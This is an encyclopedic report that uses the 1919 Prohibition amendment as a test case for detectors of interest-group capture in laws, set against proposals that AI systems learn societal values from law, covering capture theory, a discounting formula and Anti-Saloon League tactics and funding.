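# National Prohibition as a test of interest-group capture detectors

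## Prohibition, and why a capture detector would be tested on it

The Eighteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drink throughout the country. The states completed its ratification on 16 January 1919, the ban took effect a year later, and the country repealed the amendment in December 1933. It is the only amendment the United States has repealed. Americans call both the policy and the period Prohibition, and people at the time called its supporters "dry" and its opponents "wet".

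Critics have long described the Eighteenth Amendment as the work of an organised minority, led by a lobby called the Anti-Saloon League. This is an accusation of capture, which means that an organised group turned the law away from the public's interest or wishes. Scholars define capture in rival ways, and the choice of definition affects the verdict. A capture detector is any procedure, run by people or by software, that takes evidence about how a law came to pass and estimates how likely it is that a group captured it. Testing a detector on Prohibition means asking whether it would have flagged the amendment in January 1919, and whether the flag would have been correct.

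Some AI researchers propose that AI systems should learn a society's values partly from its laws. A law that a narrow group won against the public's wishes would mislead such a system about those values. Its designers would want to detect such laws and give them less weight, and they would need to test their method on cases whose history is well known.

### From the 1914 vote to repeal

An amendment normally begins in Congress, where two-thirds of the members voting in each house must approve it. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify it, through either their legislatures or specially elected conventions, as Congress chooses. There were 48 states in 1919, so 36 had to agree and any 13 could have blocked the change.

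| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 December 1914 | The House of Representatives votes 197 to 190 for a prohibition amendment: a majority, but 61 votes short of two-thirds |
| 1 August 1917 | The Senate approves a new version, 65 to 20 |
| 17 December 1917 | The House approves it, 282 to 128, with eight votes to spare; the Senate accepts the House's changes the next day |
| 8 January 1918 | Mississippi becomes the first state to ratify |
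| 16 January 1919 | Nebraska becomes the thirty-sixth, which completes ratification |
| 28 October 1919 | Congress passes the Volstead Act, the law that enforces the amendment, over President Wilson's veto |
| 17 January 1920 | The ban takes effect |
| 5 December 1933 | Utah completes the ratification of the Twenty-first Amendment, which repeals the Eighteenth |

The amendment bans "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. The Volstead Act defined them strictly, as any drink with 0.5% alcohol or more, which included beer and wine as well as spirits.

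National Prohibition is a useful test case because the Eighteenth Amendment had such strong formal signs of agreement and was then completely reversed. Both houses of Congress passed it by more than two to one. The states had seven years to ratify it, and enough did so within thirteen months. Eventually 46 of the 48 ratified it, all except Connecticut and Rhode Island. An ordinary statute has to clear a much lower bar, so anyone who treats law as a record of what people agree on would initially give the amendment a great deal of weight. But members of Congress and state legislators cast every vote, and the amendment never went to the voters themselves. The country repealed it less than fifteen years later.

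### Law as evidence of what people value

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023), first circulated in 2022, was an early and full statement of the proposal. Nay starts from the problem that designers of AI systems cannot write down in advance how desirable every action would be in every situation a system might meet. Legislators likewise cannot foresee every case to which a statute will apply, and over centuries lawyers have developed ways of coping with this. Nay therefore suggests that AI systems treat public law as a store of judgements that a democratic process has endorsed. For example, a statute against firing gay workers is a sign that many people disapprove of such firings, and a ban on using a phone while driving gives some idea of how people trade convenience against risk.

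Nay prefers this source to the alternatives. Opinion polls rarely cover local or obscure matters, and their results shift with the wording of the question. Moral philosophers disagree, and no institution has the authority to settle their disagreements. Legislatures can settle disagreements among their members and revise the result as opinion changes, so a system that kept reading the law would keep up with society more or less automatically. It would keep up only as fast as the law changed. A system that learned from the Constitution would have kept counting the Eighteenth Amendment as a current American value until its repeal in December 1933.

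Nay also recognises the objection that organised interests get laws passed. Drawing on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, he answers that legislators mostly pass what voters want, because those who defy or misjudge public opinion risk losing their seats. On this account, a statute resembles a summary of all the polls that legislators consulted, each weighted by their professional judgement of its reliability. Nay concludes that legislation largely reflects what citizens believe, despite special interests.

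That may well be true of the average law, but it's little help in finding the exceptions. The argument also fits 1919 less well than the present, because scientific opinion polling in the United States dates from the 1930s. The legislators who voted on Prohibition judged public opinion from election results, state referendums, newspapers, letters, petitions and lobbyists, and a well-run campaign can produce a lot of letters and petitions.

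Nay came close to asking for a remedy when he called methods for weighting public law by its "estimated expressive power" an important open research area. He wanted such estimates to consider whether a law expresses the views of groups historically marginalized in politics. *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, his later restatement, describes law as "an engine, and a camera" because it both shapes conduct and gives a picture of what people value. He adds that designers will also need ethics where the law is silent or prejudiced. A capture detector would be one way to tell when the law gives a distorted picture of people's values.

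### Obeying a law and learning from it

Much of the recent work on AI and law is about making AI systems follow the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer for a person or an organisation, should refuse to break the law even when the person they serve orders them to. They argue this most strongly for agents that work for governments. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report why supporters of the idea see advantages in constraining AI by law rather than by moral principles. Democratic institutions made the law, it comes from a small set of recognised sources, it tends to be more precise, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

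*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field. Some of the research it covers is on making AI systems comply with the content of legal rules. Some is on applying the methods judges use to interpret unclear texts, and some is on using legal relationships, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, as models for how an AI system should treat its user. The paper treats compliance with law as a minimum for good behaviour, because law encodes only a small part of what a community values.

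Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, is closer to Nay. He argues that earlier writers mostly treated law as a way to identify bad behavior by AI systems. He would also use it as a stock of worked solutions from which a system can learn how to act. One of his reasons is that law in a democracy has a better claim to legitimacy than any rival set of rules, since people with different ethical commitments fight in the legislature over which values will bind everyone.

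A captured law can mislead an AI assistant that learns values from it, but capture doesn't change what obeying the law requires. If a customer in 1925 asked an assistant to arrange a truckload of Canadian whisky for a club in Detroit, an assistant that obeys the law would refuse, whether or not the Anti-Saloon League had captured Congress. But a magazine editor might ask whether readers would take offence at a story whose likeable hero drinks. No law answers that (the amendment never banned drinking itself), so the assistant would have to estimate what Americans think. If it took the amendment at face value, it would report that most of them disapprove of alcohol, even if the law reflected the League's influence rather than public opinion.

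When a detector flags a law, a discounting rule gives that law less weight as evidence of values. The rule is meant only for the editor's question, so the assistant still refuses the whisky order.

In practice the two can be hard to separate. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique of the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, points out that a system has to follow either the letter of a law or its spirit. A system that follows the letter can exploit loopholes. One that follows the spirit must work out what the law was for, which brings back the uncertain value judgements that relying on law was supposed to avoid. The Volstead Act, for example, let people make "nonintoxicating cider and fruit juices" at home, but fruit juice ferments when it is left to stand. An assistant that thought the public firmly supported Prohibition would read the exemption narrowly.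 One that had discounted the amendment might read it generously, in which case the discount would have changed how the assistant obeys the law. Designers could limit this effect, though probably not remove it, by tying interpretation to the text and to court rulings.

### A discounting rule in numbers

Suppose an AI system knows nothing about American opinion on alcohol and starts by estimating that 50% of the public supports a national ban. It then learns that the country has adopted the Eighteenth Amendment. Suppose also that giving the amendment full weight as evidence should raise the estimate to 75%. Both figures are illustrative.

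The detector reports a probability, *p*, that an organised group captured the law. In the simplest version of the rule, a captured law is worth nothing as evidence. The right estimate is then 75% if there was no capture and 50% if there was, and the system averages the two according to their probabilities:

estimate = (1 − *p*) × 75% + *p* × 50%

If the detector reports a capture probability of 0, the estimate is 75%. If it reports 0.6, the estimate is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50%, or 60%. The amendment then moves the estimate by 10 points instead of 25, keeping two-fifths of its weight. If the detector reports 1, the estimate stays at 50%, as it would without the amendment. A cruder rule would halve the weight of every law whose capture probability is above some threshold, which here gives 62.5%.

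The detector's mistakes carry over into the estimate of public support. If 75% of the public wanted the ban and no group had captured the law, but the detector reported 0.6, this false alarm would make the estimate 15 points too low. If a group had captured the law and true support was 50%, but the detector reported only 0.1, this miss would put the estimate at 72.5%, which is 22.5 points too high. Which mistake is worse depends on what people use the estimate for.

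The assumption that a captured law is worth nothing as evidence is questionable. Lobbies seldom win with no popular support, so perhaps the figure for a captured law should be 60%, which gives an overall estimate of 66% when *p* is 0.6. Or groups may resort to capture mainly when the public is against them. If the figure for a captured law is 40%, the overall estimate falls to 54%. A detector supplies only *p*. Somebody still has to decide what can be inferred about the public from a captured law, and a bad discounting rule can produce a bad estimate even if the detector is good.

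### Replies to the objection that law is flawed

Boeglin considers the objection that law is unrepresentative, even in democracies, and entrenches those who already hold power. He replies that even if this is true, the remedy is to reform the law for everyone. He sees no reason why the law's flaws should let AI systems follow different rules from the ones people impose on themselves.

This is a persuasive answer about obedience. A country that dislikes its liquor laws should change them, and software that quietly ignored them would be a poor substitute. But the answer doesn't solve the problem of learning from captured law, because a discounting rule exempts nobody from obeying the law. A historian may obey a statute and still doubt that it ever expressed the public will, and an AI system could do the same. Reform is also slow, and the group that captured a law may be well placed to defend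 it. Thirteen states could have blocked the repeal of Prohibition, the same number that could have blocked its adoption. Even after repeal, the old law stays in the historical record, and a system may still be learning from it a century later.

Boeglin makes a further, stronger objection to discounting. He argues that some set of norms has to guide an AI system, and that the alternatives to law have serious problems of legitimacy and workability of their own. The arithmetic above partly supports him. When the system discounts a law, its estimate moves back towards the initial 50%, which no legislature voted for. Whoever sets that starting figure gains influence each time the detector flags a law.

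Kolt and colleagues, writing about unjust laws, hold that an AI system should refuse to carry out those that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about tax laws that extract money from most of the population and whose legality nobody challenges, a case that looks very much like capture. They warn against letting AI systems choose which laws to follow, because such discretion could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and, in time, erode the rule of law. They also consider aligning systems with international human rights where domestic law violates them, but it is hard to see which human right a ban on selling beer would violate. Their survey mentions regulatory capture itself only as a parallel, in a passage on AI systems that might help to write the laws that govern them.

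Their warning is about following laws, so it does not literally apply to a system that obeys every law but treats some laws as weaker evidence of what society values. Part of the worry still applies, because the losers in almost any political fight can say that a special interest beat them. A detector that gave such claims too much weight would exclude the winners' laws from that evidence. If many AI systems shared one detector, they would all repeat its errors. These risks are a reason to measure how often a detector gives false alarms before anyone relies on it.

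### Running the test as of January 1919

A fair test has to keep hindsight out. Anyone who studies the amendment now knows about the speakeasies, the gangsters and the repeal, and any language model trained on ordinary books about the period has been exposed to the same information. The test therefore needs an evidence date, with all later information excluded. Here that date is 16 January 1919, when Nebraska's vote completed ratification. The detector may use the congressional votes, the campaign that preceded them and whatever people then knew about public opinion, but not the Volstead Act, which came nine months later, or anything about how the ban worked out.

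The detector's output then needs to be checked against an answer key, which is a verdict on whether the law was captured that the judges reach independently of the detector. Repeal is not a reliable answer key, because a country can repeal a law for reasons that have nothing to do with how it was passed.

No one appears to have published a test of a capture detector on Prohibition. A detector works from capture indicators, which are single observable signs such as who drafted a law or who paid for the campaign. The indicator readings in the following sections are original to this report. They are based on evidence that historians and political scientists gathered for other purposes, and another reader could score some of it differently.

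## Deciding what would count as capture

A tester has to define capture before reading the evidence, and the definition can settle the result by itself. If a law can be captured only by the industry it regulates, nobody captured the Eighteenth Amendment, because it closed down that industry. If any organised minority can capture a law, whether the Amendment was captured depends largely on what most Americans wanted in 1919.

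Engstrom (2013) starts from the usual definition of capture as policy that moves away from the public interest and towards a regulated industry. He points out that this presupposes some idea of what the public interest is. It also involves a claim about what the government would otherwise have done. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, distinguishes using the word to describe who has power over a policy from using it to accuse officials of failing the public. Proving that the Anti-Saloon League dominated Congress would therefore not be enough to show that the public got a law it didn't want.

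### Industries that acquire their own regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have identified it with the idea ever since.

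Stigler treats law as something that groups get from political parties in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign contributions. An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, fixed prices, or measures against rival products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine). The public loses more in total than the industry gains, but each person loses only a little, so few voters find the question worth studying. Stigler's example is the American quota on imported oil, which cost the country $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He thought informed voters would reject it in any direct vote.

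Prohibition fits this pattern badly, since brewers and distillers did not seek it. Stigler knew that some regulation hurts the regulated industry, and heavy taxes on whiskey were one of his examples. He called such cases exceptional and said the same theory could explain them. One way to explain Prohibition would be to find another industry that gained from it, as butter producers gain from curbs on margarine. Soft drink makers are an obvious candidate.

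Another way is to stretch the theory beyond industries. Stigler writes in passing of "an industry (or other group of like-minded people)" using the state for its purposes, and a temperance society is such a group. He also thought that the political system enacts many of the strong preferences of minorities while ignoring the weaker ones of majorities. But if like-mindedness is enough, the theory covers nearly every law anyone has campaigned for. Stigler's followers have not generally read it so broadly. ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago, reports that the economist Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, readily admits that it has no role for advocacy groups such as Greenpeace.

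### Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that scholars find capture too easily. They define it as the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The definition covers legislation as well as the decisions of agencies. Anyone who alleges capture should, in their view, supply three things:

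1. a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning a stated account that evidence or argument could overturn;
2. a shift in policy away from the public interest and towards the special interest;
3. action and intent by the special interest in pursuit of that shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The model of the public interest is the hardest of these to supply for Prohibition. Carpenter and Moss mention two approaches without choosing between them. One takes the repeated decisions of democratic majorities, or of their elected representatives, as the best measure. By that measure the amendment was in the public interest almost by definition, because two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states had approved it. The other adds up gains and losses, as welfare economics does. A tester in 1919 would have had to weigh fewer ruined families and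 fewer lost working days against lost pleasure, jobs and tax revenue, and the total would have depended on guesses about how many people would obey. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a third measure, the intent of the statutes Congress has passed. This makes sense for judging an agency that has drifted from its instructions, but not for judging the law itself.

Whichever approach a tester takes, the model has to be specific enough for evidence to count against it. "The nation needed sobriety" is too vague for that, but state referendum results bear on the claim that most adults would have voted to keep beer legal.

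The shift required for capture is also hard to identify, because many states had already banned saloons before 1919. The relevant change is from that mix of state laws to a national ban, and some other states would have passed bans anyway.

Carpenter and Moss count a case as capture only if the industry knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. It isn't enough that the industry had a motive or benefited. They quote a P. D. James novel: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Their book includes an example of a false alarm. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later scholars concluded that established stations had captured the commission to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look at the record found essentially no evidence of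 capture, and that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

Causation is also hard to establish for Prohibition, because other things changed before 1917 besides the dry campaign. Boudreaux and Pritchard, in *The Price of Prohibition* (1994), argue that the income tax made the ban affordable. Liquor taxes had supplied about a third of federal revenue for several decades before the First World War. The modern income tax, introduced in 1913, supplied about 16% of revenue in 1916, twice that share in 1917 and almost two-thirds in 1918. In October 1917, two months before it proposed the amendment, Congress passed the law behind the 1918 increase. If Boudreaux and Pritchard are right, dry pressure alone would not have been enough, though it could still have caused an appreciable part of the shift.

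Read literally, the definition excludes Prohibition, because the regulated industry lost heavily. But Carpenter and Moss explain in a note that "regulated industry" is a convenient shorthand. Labour unions can also capture regulation, as can activists who value some outcome more than the public does. Prohibition could qualify if "industry" is replaced with "interest group".

This wider reading makes the intent requirement hard to apply. Most drys believed that a ban would help everybody, including drinkers, so they were not knowingly working against the public. One way to address this is to look at what they knew about what the public wanted. A campaigner who believed that most voters opposed a ban, and who worked to keep the question away from them, intended to override the public even if the motive was benevolent.

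In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach calls the definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss concede that proof is elusive even in what they consider the best American case, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business. Shapiro would use a looser standard, presuming capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour and leaving the agency to rebut the charge. Wallach criticises a similar test, used by a contributor to the book, because it can't tell capture from a business honestly winning the argument. A detector built to the strict standard will tend to miss captured laws, while a looser one will raise more false alarms. Carpenter and Moss knowingly accept the misses because they think scholars currently find capture too readily.

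They also insist that capture comes in degrees. It is weak if the law still does more good than having no law, and strong if the public would be better off without it. Moss and Carpenter put this in symbols. Let *B* be a regulation's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify regulating. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if

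*B* − *K* ≥ η

and capture is strong if

*B* − *K* − *C* < η

Suppose a law closing the saloons would have brought benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and that any net benefit justifies a law, so η is 0. A lobby then gets the law extended to ban all alcohol. If the extension lowers the net benefit by 25, from 40 to 15, the capture is weak. If it lowers the net benefit by 50, the public ends up 10 worse off than with no law, and the capture is strong.

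The discounting rule described earlier does not allow for degrees of capture. When a detector reports 0.6, the rule treats this as a 60% chance that the law is worthless as evidence. That is different from finding that a lobby certainly distorted the law, but only partly. A partly captured law still shows that people wanted something done about drink, so a designer who discounted it as though it were wholly captured would lose good evidence.

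### Who expected to gain and who expected to pay

According to Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policy changes by whether they concentrate their costs and benefits on a few people or disperse them among many. Wilson was sceptical of capture theory. He sent students to study government agencies to test it, and he developed his own account in the concluding chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), according to Contemporary Thinkers' guide to the book.

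| | Concentrated benefits | Dispersed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| Dispersed costs | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Stigler's oil quota is client politics because a few companies gain a lot and everyone else pays a little. Stanford's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a business-school handout, lists spending on rivers and harbors as another example, and closing loopholes as an example of entrepreneurial politics. In entrepreneurial politics, the losers are few and have a strong reason to organise, while the winners are scattered, so a reform usually needs someone to mobilise support for it.

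Prohibition looks like entrepreneurial politics, the reverse of the classic capture pattern. Its costs fell heavily on brewers, distillers and saloonkeepers, while its promised benefits were spread over families, employers and taxpayers. If this classification is right, we should expect a powerful dry lobby, since a weaker one would not have beaten a rich and threatened industry. A detector that treated every effective lobby as a sign of capture would also flag laws against air pollution.

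But Prohibition also imposed losses on millions of drinkers. Counting those losses moves Prohibition towards majoritarian politics, where both costs and benefits are widely spread. It also changes how much reassurance the amendment procedure offers. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1993), in *Rewriting the Constitution*, argue that amendments can pass either when agreement is very wide or when the people who stand to lose are too diffuse to oppose them effectively. Drinkers were diffuse but the liquor industry was not, so its defeat needs another explanation. Munger and Schaller (1997), in *The Prohibition-Repeal Amendments*, argue that producers failed to mobilise effectively in 1919.

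Dispersed benefits can also hide concentrated ones. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws against selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists support such a law because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. A politician who votes for the law pleases both groups, which need not cooperate. Boudreaux and Pritchard, who cite Yandle in their essay on Prohibition, describe ideological and commercial support as largely interchangeable for a politician seeking re-election.

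A bootlegger in this sense is anyone who profits from a rule that others support on principle. In 1919 that could have included firms selling other drinks, and perhaps factory owners who wanted sober workers. Munger and Schaller find that moral and economic arguments for Prohibition worked together in 1919 but no longer did by 1933. An economic argument is weaker evidence of capture than a commercial sponsor, because a preacher whom no manufacturer pays may still say that sobriety raises output. Firms are evidence of capture only if they expected to gain and joined the campaign. If they contributed little, their presence is almost no evidence, because most laws make somebody richer.

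### Whether a mass movement can capture a legislature

If the drys had won Prohibition with sermons, petitions and votes, and no business had taken part, many people would call the result democracy. Citizens have a right to petition, and people who care about only one issue have as much right to vote as anyone else. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution*, a chapter of their 1962 book, noted that scholars had increasingly come to accept pressure groups as inevitable in a democracy. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation is less likely to count as capture when repeated elections have sanctioned it, and the same reasoning counts against calling the amendment capture. Voters elected a new House in November 1916, before Congress passed the amendment, and another in November 1918, while the states were still ratifying it.

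Some scholars see the amendment as a defeat for capture. According to a summary in Georgetown Law's *Related Citations*, John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport treat it as a case of the amendment process overcoming vested interests. This reading would fit what Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture", in which firms keep regulation weaker than the public interest requires. If brewers had spent years blocking liquor laws that most people wanted, capture came before 1917 and the dry movement ended it.

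But a group can override a majority with votes as well as with money. Stigler includes votes among the things a group provides in exchange for legislation, and Carpenter and Moss list voting blocs and volunteer labour among the tools that special interests use on legislators. They also cite James Madison, who in 1787 defined a faction as a group united by passion or interest against the rights of others or the good of the whole community. That definition can include majorities and groups driven by moral zeal.

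An honest campaign could produce a law that most voters oppose. For example, a district might have 100 voters, of whom 60 oppose a ban on alcohol and 40 favour it. Ten of the 40 will vote for any candidate who supports the ban, whatever else that candidate stands for. The other 90 voters choose on other issues and split evenly, 45 to 45. If only one candidate supports the ban, that candidate wins by 55 to 45. Both candidates therefore support it, and the winner votes for it in Congress. If every district were like this one, Congress would pass the ban unanimously, without any bribery or deception, even though 60% of voters opposed it.

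A defender of the law could reply that the 60 opponents didn't mind it enough to change their votes, and that a democracy should give some weight to how strongly people feel. This has some merit, but the same reasoning would excuse the oil quota, which survives because the companies care about it a great deal and motorists hardly notice it.

Blame matters less for an AI system that learns values from law than it does for historians. In the example, a system that took the unanimous vote at face value would badly overestimate support for the ban, even if the campaign had been fair. It therefore makes sense to define capture more widely, as any organised minority obtaining a law that most citizens do not want. Under this definition a mass movement can capture a legislature, although its size is evidence against capture, because its members are part of the public whose wishes are in question.

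The wider definition replaces the public interest with public wishes, which are easier to measure. If 40% of people favour a law, 25% oppose it and 35% don't care, most people do not positively want it, even though supporters outnumber opponents. Calling that capture would condemn much ordinary legislation, so the definition should require opponents to outnumber supporters. A tester also has to say whose wishes count. In January 1919 most states still denied women the full vote, and Southern states kept most black citizens from the polls. A referendum from the period therefore records the wishes of voters, which may differ from those of citizens as a whole.

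### Choosing the indicators

Carpenter complains in ProMarket that society has never settled on the red flags for capture, so a tester has to assemble a list. The definitions above suggest seven capture indicators. Four are pressure indicators, which look at organised groups:

- Drafting: did an outside group write the law or its key terms?
- Money: how much did supporters spend, compared with opponents?
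- Tactics: did a group reward or punish legislators over this one issue, or mislead them about public opinion?
- Expected gains: did a small set of people or firms expect to profit, and did they take part in the campaign?

The other three are representation indicators, which compare what legislators did with what their voters wanted:

- Direct votes: did legislators vote the way their own constituents had voted in referendums on the same question?
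- Voting weight: did the electoral districts give some voters much more say than others?
- Procedure: did supporters choose a route that kept the question away from voters?

All of these can have innocent explanations. A group may draft a bill because it knows the subject, and legislatures often decide matters without a referendum. In his chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, in the book with Moss, Carpenter warns that policy may match an industry's wishes because of representation, or because the industry and the public want the same thing.

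A more general limit of pressure indicators is that they measure lobbying effort rather than influence. Cary Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that people can observe lobbying but not influence, because influence is the difference between what officials did and what they would have done without the lobbying. Representation indicators alone may reveal a gap between law and public opinion without showing who caused it, since legislators may have misread their voters or followed their consciences. A strong case for capture therefore needs evidence from both kinds of indicator.

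### Fixing the evidence date

Boudreaux and Pritchard date the ratification to 29 January 1919, when the federal government certified it. Moving the evidence cutoff from 16 January to that date would hardly change the evidence. Moving it back to December 1917, when Congress sent the amendment to the states, would matter more because it would exclude the ratification votes.

A cut-off is necessary because an AI system learning from a law passed last year would have no evidence from later years, such as whether the country repealed the law fifteen years on. A detector that did well on Prohibition by using evidence from the 1920s might do badly on recent laws, for which no such later evidence exists.

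Some theories of capture also go wrong without a cut-off. Stigler held, in a later note that Carpenter and Moss quote, that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The most conspicuous winners from Prohibition in the 1920s were criminals who sold liquor, so someone applying this rule might conclude that gangsters had obtained the Eighteenth Amendment. More generally, the economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss also quote, observed that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost always succeed. Wallach reports that James Kwak, another contributor to their book, acknowledges a similar difficulty with financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis. Kwak accepts that many of the decisions look tilted towards the industry in hindsight, but says it is hard to know whether they were clearly against the public interest as people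 could have judged it at the time.

Work published after 1919 is admissible when it reports earlier facts, such as a roll call or the result of a referendum. A detector could therefore use the state ratification votes that Munger and Schaller collected, but not their main thesis, that citizens' preferences did not change wholesale between Prohibition and repeal, because it depends on the votes of 1933. Private letters that surfaced in the 1920s are doubtful because, although they describe the campaign, no detector running in January 1919 could have used them. Anyone who relies on such a letter should say so.

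With the evidence fixed at that date, the definitions compare as follows.

| Definition of capture | Could Prohibition qualify? | Indicators to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler: an industry acquires regulation for its own benefit | Not through the liquor industry; only if another industry obtained the ban | Expected gains, money, drafting |
| Carpenter and Moss, read literally: the regulated industry deliberately turns policy from the public interest to its own | No, because the regulated industry lost | None; the definition settles the matter |
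| Carpenter and Moss, with "interest group" for "industry" | Yes, given a defeasible model of the public interest and proof of intent and effect | All four pressure indicators; representation indicators too if the model rests on what voters wanted |
| Wider definition: an organised minority obtains a law that most citizens do not want | Yes, if opponents outnumbered supporters | Representation indicators for the gap between law and opinion; pressure indicators for its cause |

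## Checking for organised pressure by the Anti-Saloon League and its opponents

Most of the evidence for the four pressure indicators concerns the Anti-Saloon League. Howard Hyde Russell, a lawyer turned minister, founded the League at Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893, and for some years it barely survived. *Growing Influence*, a history from the public library in Westerville, Ohio, where the League later had its headquarters, says its leaders in the 1890s had to raise the money for their own pay. The number of churches working with the League more than doubled between 1905 and 1915, and by 1908 all but four states had a branch.

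The churches supplied audiences, volunteers and collections, but they didn't run the League. Purley Baker, who became general superintendent in 1903, turned a loose set of state bodies into a federation with national leaders and goals. Governing boards chose the officers, and the churchgoers who paid for the work had no direct vote. Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011) compares the League to a corporation. The League's staff included lawyers, statisticians, publicists and researchers, and it owned a publishing company that printed millions of pieces of literature. The leaders of an organisation like this can end up wanting more than its supporters, some of whom may have donated to close a local saloon without agreeing to a national ban on beer.

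The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in 1874, was older than the Anti-Saloon League and had wider aims. Under its best-known leader, Frances Willard, it also campaigned for vegetarianism and public ownership of utilities. According to Humanities, it brought millions of women into politics but did little to move the country towards a ban. That judgement may understate the effect of its work in schools. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, says nearly every American school used the Union's anti-alcohol lessons, so many of the men who voted in 1916 had probably grown up with them. None of the pressure indicators covers campaigns that try to change what people want. On the wider definition of capture, such a campaign should lower suspicion, because nobody is overriding the public if it has come to want a ban.

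### Tactics

Wayne Wheeler heard Russell lecture at Oberlin in 1893 and became one of the League's first full-time employees. He ran its legal office in Ohio from 1898 and moved to Washington in 1916. Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler* reports that he told the journalist Lincoln Steffens, "I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities." League voters backed whichever candidate promised to vote dry, regardless of his party or whether he drank. A candidate with 45% of the vote could win a close race if League voters also backed him.

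Wheeler's method is the mechanism in the earlier example of the 100 voters, where ten single-issue voters turned a 40% minority into a unanimous Congress. Smithsonian magazine points out that it works only when voters choose between candidates. In a referendum on drink alone, the minority would lose. The method is therefore a reason to expect that legislatures were drier than their voters, but it can't show that they were.

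The League was open about this method. In February 1913 The Home and State (1913), a dry newspaper in Dallas, told readers that "if a man is against saloons, the League is for him", and that otherwise it opposed him. A detector running in January 1919 could have found this in many dry publications.

The League proved in Ohio that it could carry out the threat. It opposed 70 sitting members of the state legislature, nearly half the total, and according to Smithsonian magazine all of them lost. It then opposed the governor, Myron Herrick, who had won in 1903 by the largest margin in the state's history. Herrick had not opposed the League's bill to let towns vote on whether to allow saloons, but he had insisted on changes before he would sign it. The League could not find a Republican to run against him, so it backed the Democrat and held more than 300 rallies. When the brewers' association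 sent its members a confidential letter asking them to help Herrick quietly, Wheeler obtained and photographed a copy, then sent thousands of prints to churches on the Sunday before the vote. Herrick lost in 1905, while every other Republican running for statewide office in Ohio won.

The Herrick case also shows that a politician who agreed with most of the League's programme had no safe middle position, because the League punished amendments much as it punished opposition. Humanities gives another example from New York, where the League's William Anderson targeted a moderate dry politician for being insufficiently dry. Opponents could expect a flood of telegrams, private investigators looking into their personal lives, and rumours about their finances. Such pressure could produce a law stricter than most of its supporters would have written.

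Much of the evidence for the League's power comes from people with a motive to exaggerate, so it should be treated with some caution. Wheeler's boasts frightened politicians, which made them easier to influence. The wets could excuse their defeat by believing that the lobby was irresistible. Humanities repeats a biographer's claim that Wheeler "controlled six Congresses", but that is not a measurement of his influence. The tactics indicator, however, concerns whether a group rewarded or punished legislators over this one issue, regardless of how often its threats worked. The League plainly did this, so the reading is a flag.

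It is harder to say whether the League also misled legislators about public opinion. Wheeler organised many telegram campaigns and demonstrations, and he called the demonstrations "petitions in boots". These efforts may have made support look bigger than it was, but real people marched and sent the telegrams.

### Money

Leading up to the 1916 elections, the League spent more than $50 million on politics in a single year at 2010 prices, according to Smithsonian magazine. That is roughly $2.5 million in the money of the time. The best-documented large donor is John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil. Dighe's *Reversal of Fortune* traces his gifts through the family archives. Rockefeller gave $2,000 in 1894, which helped the young League survive a depression, and $183,426 between 1900 and 1915. As the amendment advanced, he and his son gave $40,000 in 1917, $128,898 in 1918 and $25,000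 in the first three months of 1919.

These gifts were large, but they didn't buy the amendment. If the League kept spending about $2.5 million a year, the Rockefellers covered less than 2% of its spending in 1917 and about 5% in 1918. Dighe writes that by 1900 the League relied mainly on small donations, though he gives no percentage. A liquor trade publication that Westerville Public Library quotes warned its readers that the League had "financial capitalists with very long purses", but also that hundreds of thousands of men, women and children subscribed through their churches.

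Some branches relied more heavily on the Rockefellers. Over half of the family's donations from 1900 to 1915 went to the New York League. In 1921 the family's adviser Raymond Fosdick calculated that its gifts had made up almost a quarter of that branch's income in the previous financial year. A detector could not use this figure because it falls after the evidence date, but it is a reason not to assume that small donors fully funded every branch.

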